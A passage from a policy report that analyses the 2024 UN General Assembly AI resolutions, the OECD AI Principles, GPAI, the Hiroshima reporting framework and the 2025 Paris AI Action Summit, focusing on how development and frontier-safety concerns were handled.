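The preamble lists the risks of badly designed or malicious AI. Nearly all are social, including slower progress on the UN's development goals, wider digital divides, discrimination, unreliable information and violations of privacy. The last item, a greater "potential risk for accidents and compound threats from malicious actors", is the closest the resolution comes to the frontier-risk frame.

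The sixth paragraph contains 17 kinds of safeguard, and most of them match these social risks. They include labels for AI-generated content, protection of copyright, training data in many languages and support for workers who lose out. A few, though, are measures that safety advocates also want:

- testing systems, and reducing the risks found, before anyone deploys them
- ways for users and outsiders to report misuse and incidents
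- investment in physical security and in the security of AI systems
- sharing information about risks, including those of "advanced" AI systems

The fourth item contains the resolution's only mention of advanced AI. The paragraph also encourages "human oversight", and its examples are human review or redress for people affected by automated decisions. These would help someone whom an algorithm had refused a benefit, but they have little to do with keeping control of a system that acts against its operators' wishes.

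The US-led resolution does not mention catastrophic risk, loss of control, biological or chemical weapons, or large cyberattacks. Thomas-Greenfield used the word "existential" in her speech, but her examples were deepfakes in elections, biased algorithms and disruption to jobs. She also named the Bletchley Declaration as one of the initiatives behind the resolution, but the resolution does not include the Declaration's warning about catastrophic harm.

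The American government had endorsed that warning less than five months earlier, so it had no objection in principle. It may have dropped the subject to win support, or never raised it at the UN. Her speech gives no sign that she regretted the omission.

So the Assembly accepted testing before deployment without saying which dangers the tests should look for. A government could cite the paragraph to justify testing whether a model helps people make a pathogen, or satisfy it by checking a recruitment tool for bias. The paragraph still has some value for safety advocates, because the Bletchley signatories had not asked one another to test anything, and a much larger group of states has now accepted the idea. But a safety institute that wanted political backing for tests of dangerous capabilities would need another source for it.

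The resolution's strongest restriction is about human rights. In the fifth paragraph, the Assembly calls on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights.

### What the non-military limit leaves out

Both resolutions cover only non-military AI. The US-led resolution includes this limit in its definition of safe, secure and trustworthy systems. In the China-led one, the Assembly says separately that the resolution "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes.

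The limit to non-military AI excludes autonomous weapons, software that selects targets and any use of AI in the command of nuclear forces. It also excludes models that a defence ministry builds for itself, however capable they are. Neither resolution has a rule for a general-purpose model that a company sells to both hospitals and armies. Read literally, the American resolution encourages governments to ensure that the model is tested for hospital use, but it does not cover the army's version.

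Yet excluding military uses does not explain why the Assembly left out catastrophic risk. A terrorist who uses a commercial model to design a pathogen is not a military user, and a civilian system could also escape its operators' control. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, also leaves out military uses, but it has a category for catastrophic and existential risks that includes loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

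Both ambassadors expected other talks to deal with military AI. Thomas-Greenfield hoped the negotiations would serve as a model for discussions of the responsible military use of AI. Fu said that China was taking part in the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons (Lederer, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*, Associated Press). He added that China broadly supported a plan by some countries to propose an Assembly resolution on military AI that year. Leaving military AI to other talks made consensus easier, since no government had to discuss its own weapons.

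### What the Chinese text added

Fu described the two resolutions as complementary, calling the American one "more general" and the Chinese one focused on capacity-building. He said China had proposed its text because the gap in AI technology between developed and developing countries was widening. The adopted version, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is narrower on safety than the American resolution. The two differ on development more in emphasis than in substance.

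| Subject | American-led resolution 78/265 | Chinese-led resolution 78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology transfer | On mutually agreed terms | On mutually agreed terms |
| Computing power | States should help developing countries use "compute resources" | No specific mention |
| Forms of help | Funding, connections, expertise, research | Similar, plus joint laboratories, training programmes and capacity-building centres |
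| Business conditions | A need that the Assembly recognises, within a longer paragraph | A separate call on the international community |
| Testing before deployment | Encouraged | No mention |
| Reporting of incidents | Encouraged | No mention |
| Catastrophic risk or loss of control | No mention | No mention |

The Chinese text makes a stronger claim for equality. The Assembly emphasises in its preamble that states "should enjoy equal opportunities" in designing and developing AI as well as using it. This matters to governments that want their own models and fear becoming permanent customers. But the same sentence includes respect for intellectual property rights, which protects the companies that own the technology.

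The practical paragraphs contain many similar limits. The Assembly encourages states to set up "voluntary" joint laboratories and to transfer technology on terms that both sides accept. It addresses this request to developed countries and to developing countries "in a position to do so". The phrase allows China to act as a donor without giving up its place among the developing countries. The resolution provides no money, and the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to report, within existing resources, on the obstacles developing countries face in building AI capacity.

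China's shorter version of "safe, secure and trustworthy" keeps the American requirements that AI be reliable, explainable and respectful of human rights, but drops "privacy preserving" and "responsible". In the Chinese-led resolution, the Assembly also aims at "minimizing" the risks of AI and asks states to weigh the benefits and risks of open-source systems. The American resolution lists risks, but the Chinese-led one names none beyond racism and other forms of algorithmic bias. It is also the source of the mild wording about "potential risks and challenges" that Natorski contrasts with Bletchley's warning.

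### The clause on business conditions

China's most pointed addition is one sentence in the sixth paragraph, in which the Assembly calls on the international community to provide a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI.

The American resolution already contained almost the same words, in a long paragraph on the private sector in which the Assembly recognised a need for companies, governments and researchers to collaborate. China took the phrase out of that paragraph and made it a direct call to the international community. Since that community includes governments, the call could now apply to a state that restricts trade in AI technology.

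Fu almost certainly meant the United States. On 21 June, ten days before the adoption, the US Treasury had proposed a rule to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. Fu told reporters that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment and would divide the world over AI standards and rules, and he called on the United States to lift them. Zhang's article also connects Fu's complaint with the export controls the United States had imposed since October 2022 to limit China's access to advanced AI chips.

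In a related sentence of the preamble, the Assembly notes with concern that actions "inconsistent with international law" could hinder the development of AI. The sentence does not identify any such action. The Chinese government can therefore cite it against American sanctions, which China regards as unlawful, and the American government can agree with it without changing its controls, since it regards them as lawful.

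Many developing countries had their own reasons to support the business clause, because they also depend on foreign chips and cloud services. But the clause does not distinguish between restrictions meant to hold back a rival and restrictions meant to keep a dangerous capability from spreading. This creates a difficulty for safety advocates who see controls on chips or model exports as a way to reduce catastrophic risk, because a government that opposed such controls could quote a sentence the Assembly adopted without objection.

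### Why the United States joined

Fu thanked the United States for its "positive role" in the process. Neither Lederer nor Zhang quotes an American official on why the country became a sponsor, so its reasons have to be inferred from the circumstances.

The American government could safely accept the text because China had built it largely from American wording. In it, the Assembly reaffirms the March resolution by name, repeats its commitment to human rights and keeps the reading of technology transfer as voluntary, which Thomas-Greenfield had defended. The business clause was unwelcome, but the United States would have found it hard to reject words it had itself proposed to the Assembly in March.

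An American objection would also have allowed China to present itself as the only one of the two powers that cared about the AI divide, since China had sponsored the American resolution and more than 100 other countries were sponsoring the Chinese one. Lederer reads the two adoptions as a sign that both governments wanted to be key players in shaping AI. A sponsor has a better claim to that role than a government that stays silent.

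The American government may also have wanted to keep communicating with China. Fu said that the leaders of both countries had discussed AI and that he hoped for closer cooperation. This motive is plausible, but the only evidence for it comes from the Chinese side.

### What consensus cost each sponsor

The American government wanted broad agreement on principles for safe AI. The U.S. State Department's *United Nations General Assembly Adopts by Consensus U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024) presented the result as the first standalone Assembly resolution to set out a global consensus approach to governing AI. To get that agreement, the US accepted a broad meaning of "safe" that includes development, copyright and linguistic diversity but leaves out the dangers it had acknowledged at Bletchley. Three months later it also endorsed a sentence that the Chinese ambassador used to criticize American policy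 on the day of adoption. It did not have to change that policy and kept its controls on chips.

China had to compromise on its stated aims. Fu wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance, because the UN was "the most representative and most inclusive international forum". In the Chinese-led resolution, the Assembly supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN only in international development cooperation, and gives it an "important role" in AI capacity-building. The American-led resolution goes further on this point, acknowledging that the UN system "uniquely contributes" to global consensus on safe AI. China also had to criticise sanctions without naming them, and it obtained no funding commitment from rich countries.

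China's subject received more follow-up than the American one. China's resolution requested a report, and China and Zambia hosted a high-level meeting on AI capacity-building, according to the United Nations' *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*. China later promoted its own international AI organisation. The American resolution contains no comparable request for a report on testing before deployment. Both resolutions left further decisions on AI to the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, a wider UN agreement on digital policy.

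## The OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the Hiroshima process

In the American-led resolution of March 2024, the UN General Assembly encouraged governments to test AI systems and collect reports of incidents, but did not define an AI system or an incident. The OECD has defined both, and its principles and definitions guide policy in many countries that had no vote on them.

### How OECD rules reach other countries

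The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains its AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. More than 50 experts from government, business, universities, trade unions and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to prepare it, and ministers adopted it that May. The five principles concern inclusive growth and sustainable development, human rights and democratic values, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. The document also makes five recommendations to governments, on research, digital infrastructure, regulation, skills and international cooperation.

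Development is listed first in the OECD AI Principles, but only as a goal for people who build and use AI. Under the principles, governments should share AI knowledge "as appropriate", and rich countries do not promise to pay for anyone else's computing power.

According to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the 36 OECD members of the time and six non-members (Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania) adhered to the Recommendation at the start. Colombia and Costa Rica have since become members. The OECD (2024) counted eight non-member adherents as of December 2023, with Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine among the newer ones. The Principles spread more widely through the G20, whose leaders met in Osaka in June 2019 and welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's. China, India, Indonesia and South Africa thus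 gave political support to ideas that the OECD had drafted.

The OECD's definition of an AI system has spread with little publicity. An AI law has to specify which software it covers, and copying an existing definition saves drafters work and makes compliance easier for companies that operate in several countries. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can affect physical or virtual environments. The European Union's AI Act uses nearly the same wording. The OECD revised the definition on 8 November 2023, a week after the Bletchley summit, to make clear that it includes generative AI. The definition covers spam filters as well as frontier models, so a government worried about frontier risk needs a further test to identify the dangerous systems.

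In May 2024 the OECD revised the Principles. Under the revised text, people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing "undue harm" or shows "undesired behaviour". This is the closest the Principles come to addressing loss of control, but the provision would apply equally to a faulty credit-scoring program. The revision also added a reference to intentional misuse, but did not mention weapons or catastrophe.

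The OECD's work on incidents may be more useful to safety advocates. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which AI leads, directly or indirectly, to harm such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of human rights. It also has a common format for reporting incidents and a public monitor that uses language models to document them. If governments adopted this format, a regulator in Brazil could compare its cases with those in Japan. The monitor also tracks hazards, which matters for frontier risk because the harms safety advocates most fear have mostly not happened yet.

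### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) began in June 2020 with 15 founding members, including India, Mexico and Singapore as well as the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. It brought governments and experts together on practical projects. The OECD hosted its secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. According to the concept note for GPAI's reform (GPAI, 2024), members failed to agree on a replacement. They extended the old arrangement by six months and considered a secretariat outside the OECD, but chose to merge GPAI with the OECD's own AI work.

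The combined partnership kept the GPAI name. It started in July 2024 with 44 countries, and the OECD (2024) said it aimed to welcome developing and emerging economies. It now has 46 member countries and the EU. The two countries that have joined since, Malta and Saudi Arabia, are not poor.

The number of developing countries in GPAI depends on how "developing" is defined. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists 46 members, of which nine belong to the G77: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, India, Saudi Arabia, Senegal and Singapore. These nine are about one in fifteen of the G77's members, and two of them, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, are rich. Mexico and Türkiye are middle-income GPAI members outside the G77. Senegal is the only African member of GPAI. China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria are not members.

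These members have considerable formal power. The Plenary, GPAI's main working body, approves reports, the work programme and new members, and decides by consensus. Members take part on an "equal footing" whether or not they belong to the OECD, so Senegal can block a report just as the United States can. The merger also cut the annual fee for members outside the OECD from €54,000 to €20,000.

The influence of GPAI members outside the OECD has limits, however. GPAI works under OECD rules of procedure, and its budget is part of the OECD's, which OECD members mostly fund. Only OECD members vote in the OECD Council, which adopts and revises the Principles on which GPAI is based. India, for example, cannot vote on changes to the Principles, although it can veto a GPAI report about them.

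Joining is also difficult. An applicant must adhere to the Principles, show that it actively promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, and have enough qualified people to nominate experts. Every existing member must then agree. The requirement for experts fits poorly with the capacity-building framing, because the countries that most need help building expertise are the least likely to meet it.

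### What India's chairmanship changed

India became GPAI's lead chair for 2024, and its priorities appear in GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), which ministers adopted in New Delhi in December 2023. They supported Indian plans for projects on fair access to computing power, datasets, algorithms, software and test facilities. They made sustainable agriculture a new priority and promised to seek members among low- and middle-income countries.

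The ministers listed risks including misinformation, unemployment, opaque systems and threats to human rights. They did not mention weapons or loss of control, although they cited the Bletchley Declaration approvingly and India had endorsed its warning six weeks earlier.

The July 2024 declaration that announced the merger is broader. In it, ministers acknowledged risks from "advanced AI systems", including malicious uses and risks to safety and security, in the same paragraph as widening digital divides, but the declaration still does not mention catastrophe. The ministers also affirmed that all members would take part equally in decisions (GPAI, 2024).

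India's chairmanship clearly changed the agenda, and it ended with equal decision-making rights inside the OECD, which India has not joined. There is less evidence that resources followed. The ministers supported projects on access to computing power but did not set a budget for them. They also promised to recruit poorer countries, but the new members so far are Malta and Saudi Arabia, neither of which is poor. In December 2023 the ministers promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity", but seven months later they merged it with the OECD's programme. The merger may have been the only affordable option after the talks on the secretariat failed.

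### The Hiroshima code and its reports

Frontier developers take part in the OECD's work mainly through the Hiroshima AI Process, which G7 leaders launched at their summit in Japan in May 2023. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study for the Brookings Institution by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), traces its history. By December 2023 the G7 had adopted guiding principles for everyone who works with AI and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced systems.

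The Hiroshima code of conduct contains 11 actions. Developers should identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, report its capabilities and limits, share information about incidents, secure their models and label AI-generated content. The risks they should examine include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. The code covers these frontier risks in more detail than the governments at Bletchley did. Only one action concerns development. It encourages developers to prioritize systems that address global problems such as climate change, health and education.

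The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) explains that the G7 asked the OECD to design a way to tell whether anybody follows the Hiroshima code of conduct. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework with 39 questions in seven sections, from risk evaluation to the sharing of AI's benefits. Organisations answer in their own words and the OECD publishes the answers in full. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not check whether the answers are true, though they may remove an organisation from the list if they later learn that its answers were false.

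In its submission to the UN's Global Dialogue, the OECD counted 25 reports by nine organisations in the first round. This seems to be a slip, since the OECD's own website lists 25 reports by 25 organisations in nine countries.

| Where the organisation is based | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
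| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Other European countries and Israel | 3 | 2 |
| China, Africa and Latin America | 0 | 0 |

Participation seems to follow diplomatic effort. Japan, which started the process, supplied the most reports in the first round, and French organisations appeared in 2026, when France chaired the G7. Infosys, an Indian technology company, is the only participant from a developing country.

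The first round included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a South Korean preparatory school, but not Meta or xAI. Chinese developers were ineligible because an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI or adheres to the Principles. Their exclusion is a serious gap in a safety measure. Zhipu.ai of China had joined the Seoul company commitments nine months before the framework opened.

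The reports vary a great deal. Anthropic's is 10 pages long and Microsoft's is 60, according to the appendix to Bogen and colleagues' study. They found that most answers were high-level and difficult to verify. Companies often did not distinguish what they already did from what they planned, and they described safety tests without giving results such as error rates. Some leading developers mostly linked to documents they had already published. This is partly because the questions are open-ended, and many ask whether a company does something but not how. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped design the framework had submitted a report.

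Still, Bogen and colleagues found that answering the questions helped organisations clarify who was responsible for what and find gaps in their own policies. Customers choosing a supplier can also read the reports. But a government would learn little from them about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a streamlined version of the Hiroshima reporting framework alongside a G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris. According to the OECD (2026), the new questions cover AI agents and depend on whether an organisation develops models, builds applications or simply uses AI. More than 50 organisations promised to report, including many small French firms and RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. At least 15 of the first 25 organisations have reported again, but Amazon, which was among those that promised, had not done so by 19 November, and neither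 had Mistral AI, France's best-known model developer.

In announcing the new version, the OECD (2026) called it the "only global framework" for companies to report on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It at least aims to be global. Making the form easier for small firms brings in more participants, and the division by role should make the reports easier to compare. Neither change gives outsiders better evidence about the few developers whose models could cause catastrophic harm.

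### A toolkit for governments

The OECD's other recent product, the AI Policy Toolkit, is for governments. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI* reports that Costa Rica started the project because many developing countries found the Principles sound but lacked the tools to turn them into policy. OECD ministers took it up in June 2025. The OECD then held workshops in Thailand, Costa Rica and Kenya to decide what the toolkit should contain. It also interviewed 14 officials and development-agency staff, none of them in Africa.

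The OECD released a first version in June 2026, and its website still labels it a pilot and a beta version. Officials answer questions on one or more of six subjects:

- governance and institutions
- research and investment
- energy, internet connections and computing power
- data
- the adoption of AI
- skills and education

Governments answer each of the toolkit's questions with "no", "planned", "in progress" or "yes". A search tool then uses language models to find examples of what other governments have done, preferably in the same region. The questions depend on a country's circumstances, so one without suitable chips does not have to explain its policy on access to supercomputers. The toolkit gives no scores, partly because officials at the Latin American workshop wanted guidance rather than evaluation.

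None of the toolkit's six subjects is frontier risk, and its published design does not mention testing models for dangerous capabilities. The closest items are oversight bodies and guidance on responsible use. Costa Rica's minister, writing for the OECD (2026) about the toolkit's release, said that managing the risks of advanced AI requires international cooperation, but her example was a lesson from the workshops that no part of the toolkit covers.

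Such gaps may last because, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, the questionnaire leaves out any policy for which the OECD's collection holds no relevant example. Officials will therefore see only what some government has already tried and recorded. The OECD acknowledges in its *AI Policy Toolkit* guide that it has too few examples from poorer countries and that the platform works only in English.

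The toolkit's advice adds capacity, since a ministry with five people cannot search 2,000 policies by itself. But the toolkit does not provide the chips, money or trained staff that developing countries mostly ask for at the UN.

### Rules made without those who must follow them

Okolo and Raji object that the Principles are spreading without most developing countries, and their concern is who writes the rules. A government that adheres to the Principles accepts a finished text. If it copies the OECD's definition of AI into its law, it also accepts someone else's decision about which software counts as AI. A local company that sells to Europe may have to follow that definition even if its own government never adopts it. In a May 2026 speech on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, a Chinese official made the broader point, warning against letting AI become "a game of the rich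 countries and the wealthy". The complaint serves China's interests, though it may still be valid.

In its submission to the UN, the OECD defended its role without replying directly to its critics. It pointed to its network of more than 500 experts and its record of more than 2,200 policy initiatives, and asked the UN not to duplicate existing work. It also argued that participation means little unless countries have the knowledge to take part, and presented the toolkit workshops as one way to provide that knowledge.

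Speed is another argument for the OECD. It went from its first expert meeting to an adopted standard in about eight months. The General Assembly adopted its first standalone resolution on AI almost five years later. Adherence to the OECD standard is open and voluntary.

This is a good defence of using the OECD's technical work but a weaker one of letting the OECD decide the rules, because open adherence lets a country accept or refuse a text but not amend it. In the submission, the OECD seems to see the UN mainly as a way to reach a larger audience, with policymakers elsewhere "benefiting from existing definitions, data and expert insights". GPAI comes closer to answering the objection because its members share decisions, but most developing countries are not members, and any existing member can block them from joining.

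Japan has also tried to widen support through the Hiroshima Friends Group, which lets governments back the process without being in the G7. Bogen and colleagues put its membership at 57 countries and one region in January 2026. *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes efforts to bring in more of the Global South. Members support a code that the G7 has already written, so the group does more to add supporters than to give other countries a say in drafting.

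### Separate tracks under one roof

The OECD presented the toolkit and the new reporting framework at the same event on 2 June 2026. The draft agenda, in the OECD's *Advancing International Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gave each about 50 minutes. Ministers and officials from Costa Rica, Uruguay, Thailand and Japan were to discuss the toolkit, which offers policy advice. The panel on the reporting framework, which concerns AI developers, was drawn from Microsoft, a Danish technology company, a Canadian research institute and SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk. It included no representatives of developing countries.

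The OECD works on frontier risk elsewhere. *Projects*, the personal page of a contributor to its AI work, lists an expert panel on risk thresholds for frontier AI, organised by the OECD and Britain's AI Safety Institute, and a public consultation on the same subject. Governments at the Seoul summit had promised to prepare proposals on such thresholds. This work, too, has no visible connection to the toolkit.

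The two tracks overlap in places. GPAI ministers have discussed reporting by developers and the toolkit as parts of one work programme. According to a Japanese-language outline from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, a plan that the Friends Group adopted in March 2026 includes a workshop on both, which the OECD, Japan and Thailand are to run together. The plan also lists Egypt's communications ministry, Anthropic, Google and the UN Development Programme as partners in sharing information about AI governance.

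None of this is issue linkage, because no government accepted a safety duty in return for the toolkit, and no company has to help poorer countries to appear on the Hiroshima list. Separating development from safety has kept disputes over money out of the reporting framework, but it has also left developing countries with little reason to care whether developers report honestly.

The OECD could connect the two with little extra work by adding questions on evaluating models and reporting incidents to the toolkit. It already has a format for reporting incidents, and it could draw on examples of government testing from Britain, Japan and South Korea, which all have institutes for this purpose.

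## The Paris AI Action Summit, 2025

France hosted the next summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, compared with about 150 at Bletchley. The French government had replaced "safety" in the title with "action", and the summit's statement contains almost nothing about severe harm. The United States and Britain, which had done most to put that subject on the agenda, did not endorse the statement.

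### From safety to action

The new name was already in use by July 2024, when Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for AI, explained it on the Washington AI Network Podcast (2024). She thought "safety" drew attention to risks and kept people from "being on the front foot". By "action" she meant that governments should produce something concrete after two summits of voluntary promises. Her main aim was to give people in Africa, Latin America, Southeast Asia and parts of Europe access to computing power, data and practical training. She said she heard demand for this wherever she went, and doubted that talk of frontier models meant much to ordinary citizens.

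The French government also had domestic reasons. Bouverot had co-chaired a national commission on AI that reported to Macron in March 2024. According to *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024), the commission largely dismissed frontier risk as hype and suggested that the hype served to justify barriers protecting the dominant American companies. The US government required cloud companies to report foreigners who trained powerful models, which the commission saw as an attempt to slow foreign competitors. One such competitor was the French developer Mistral, then valued at $2 billion, which releases some of its models openly. French negotiators had also tried to weaken the EU AI Act's rules for powerful models.

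Pouget advised France to do more than deny the British and American view of risk, and suggested emphasising dangers that more countries cared about, such as concentrated power, disrupted work and the loss of languages. The organisers did something similar. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* page lists five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under "trust in AI". The agenda did not mention the possibility of an AI system escaping human control, and Bouverot said there was no evidence of that risk. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* reported that the summit's new name had worried safety advocates well before the event.

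Firstpost's *Modi, Macron, Musk & Trump* (2025) reported in mid-January 2025 that India would co-chair the summit, but Indian officials had been involved for longer. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes a working group they led for India and France. Over seven months, 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil-society organisations met to map existing AI governance, including safety frameworks, and find points of consensus.

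### What governments endorsed

The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* is short. Its longest passages are about access, energy and work.

| Subject | What governments endorsed | Planned follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The "need and urgency" of reducing inequalities and helping developing countries build AI capacity | A platform and incubator for public-interest AI, with no sum named |
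| Environment | Sharing knowledge to encourage investment in sustainable AI | An observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency |
| Work | Better knowledge of what AI does to jobs, and AI that improves skills and working conditions | A network of observatories |
| Market power | Avoiding concentration while helping innovation to thrive | None |
| Safety | "Trust and Safety" as a condition for AI's benefits | Further work on information integrity and transparency |

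The language on capacity is firmer than in the Bletchley Declaration, which only welcomed efforts to build it. The platform is meant to support projects on data, computing, talent, financing and auditing. But on energy and work, governments mostly agreed to collect information. They set no limit on AI's electricity use and promised nothing to workers who lose their jobs.

In the statement's three-sentence paragraph on safety, governments commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments launched there, and promise to keep working on information integrity and transparency. In diplomacy, "note" implies neither approval nor disapproval. The only specific danger in the paragraph is to information integrity. The statement does not mention catastrophic harm, frontier models, biological weapons or loss of control, and it does not include the proposals on risk thresholds that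 ministers at Seoul had planned.

The copy of the summit statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, including China and India, as well as the EU and the African Union Commission. More governments may have joined soon afterwards, since Climate Action gave a figure of 61 countries on 13 February. The Canadian list includes all 27 EU members but only 16 members of the G77. Six of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration are missing: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the ministers' statement at Seoul.

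### The American refusal

The US government did not publish its reasons for refusing to sign the declaration, as the Law Gazette noted, so the evidence comes from press reports and Vice President JD Vance's speech. The Times reported in *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* that the Trump administration, then three weeks old, opposed the language on "inclusive and sustainable" AI and had pushed the organisers to remove it. According to *France’s AI Action Summit*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, American officials also disliked the emphasis on multilateral institutions.

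Vance's speech was mostly about regulation. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he told the leaders he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", and he criticised two EU laws, the Digital Services Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). He also promised to keep American AI free of "ideological bias".

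The Paris statement does not regulate anybody, so Vance's complaint about regulation cannot fully explain why the United States refused to sign it. The objection to inclusion and sustainability fits the text better. Together, the two objections show that the new administration wanted neither international safety rules nor a multilateral programme for closing the AI divide, though it did endorse the New Delhi summit's declaration a year later.

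### The British refusal

The British government gave reasons for not signing the statement and has kept to them. In a letter of July 2025, Twycross (2025), a government minister, told a member of the House of Lords that Britain had agreed with much of the statement, but that the text lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Britain signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it was not objecting to the environmental agenda.

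Britain appears to have objected as a safety advocate, because it rejected the text as too weak on the subject it had brought to Bletchley. The thin safety paragraph supports that reading, but neither Twycross nor the prime minister's spokesman named a sentence that Britain had tried to add. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, found it hard to see what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

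Many people suspected that Britain was following the United States. UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work with American partners. Downing Street denied the connection, and the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* quotes its claim not to know the American reasons. A few days later the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name fits the reasons Britain gave, but it would also have pleased a US administration that disliked the word "safety", so it does not show whether Britain was following the United States.

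### Money and new bodies

The largest new project for development was Current AI, a foundation that supports public goods such as high-quality datasets and open-source tools. The French government announced that it would start with $400 million, about four times the £80 million that Britain and its partners had announced at Bletchley for AI projects. The foundation's backers include the governments of Chile, Finland, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, along with philanthropies and companies such as Salesforce. Poorer countries are sponsors alongside rich ones, which gives them a better position than they would have as recipients.

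The foundation attached no safety conditions to its money, so no government took on a safety duty to obtain it. Its work on open datasets can help developers in Nairobi or Lagos, but the foundation does not provide large amounts of computing power.

The French organisers also launched a coalition on environmentally sustainable AI with two UN agencies. The French Ecology Ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) counted 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries. Another initiative, ROOST, develops free tools that help online platforms detect child sexual abuse material, with support from Discord, OpenAI and Roblox. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), the Stanford scholar Rob Reich called ROOST a bright spot, though he regretted the summit's treatment of safety.

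Macron secured more than €109 billion in investment commitments for AI in France, over 250 times the initial funding for Current AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, presented a European plan worth €200 billion, of which companies and investors had pledged €150 billion.

### What became of the Seoul promises

The companies that promised safety frameworks at Seoul were due to publish them by the Paris summit. Many did, according to CSIS, but none presented its framework at the official event. Company executives used the stage to announce products and talk about innovation.

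In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that participants hastily organised sessions on security threats and company frameworks in hotels around the city. The summit's organisers gave a back room to the discussion of the first full International AI Safety Report, which Bengio and his colleagues had released less than two weeks earlier.

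Bouverot had said in July 2024 that the summit should "take stock" of existing commitments rather than add new ones. This was a sensible aim, since companies faced no penalty for breaking their commitments. But in Paris, governments did not compare the companies' frameworks or ask why some companies had not produced one. The frameworks remained on company websites, and governments missed a chance to hold the companies publicly to their promises.

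### The complaints and the organisers' answer

Bengio told Axios that science showed major risks soon enough that leaders needed to take them much more seriously, and that the summit had missed the chance to do so (*"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, 2025). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, urged countries not to sign the statement because it was vague and unambitious. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that present harms had also received little attention, so the summit had not simply replaced frontier risk with bias and workers' rights, which critics had wanted Bletchley to address.

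The organisers answered that the earlier debate had been unrealistic and too exclusive. In her introduction to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, Bouverot presents the summit as a move from science fiction to reality, guided by inclusiveness. She had also promised that work on testing would continue in the network of safety institutes.

Some outside experts shared her view of the old agenda. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats, although they too thought the summit had missed an opportunity. A Tech Policy Press commentary, *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, argued that politicians had adopted "AI safety" as a malleable term because they were embarrassed to endorse fears of extinction but afraid to dismiss them.

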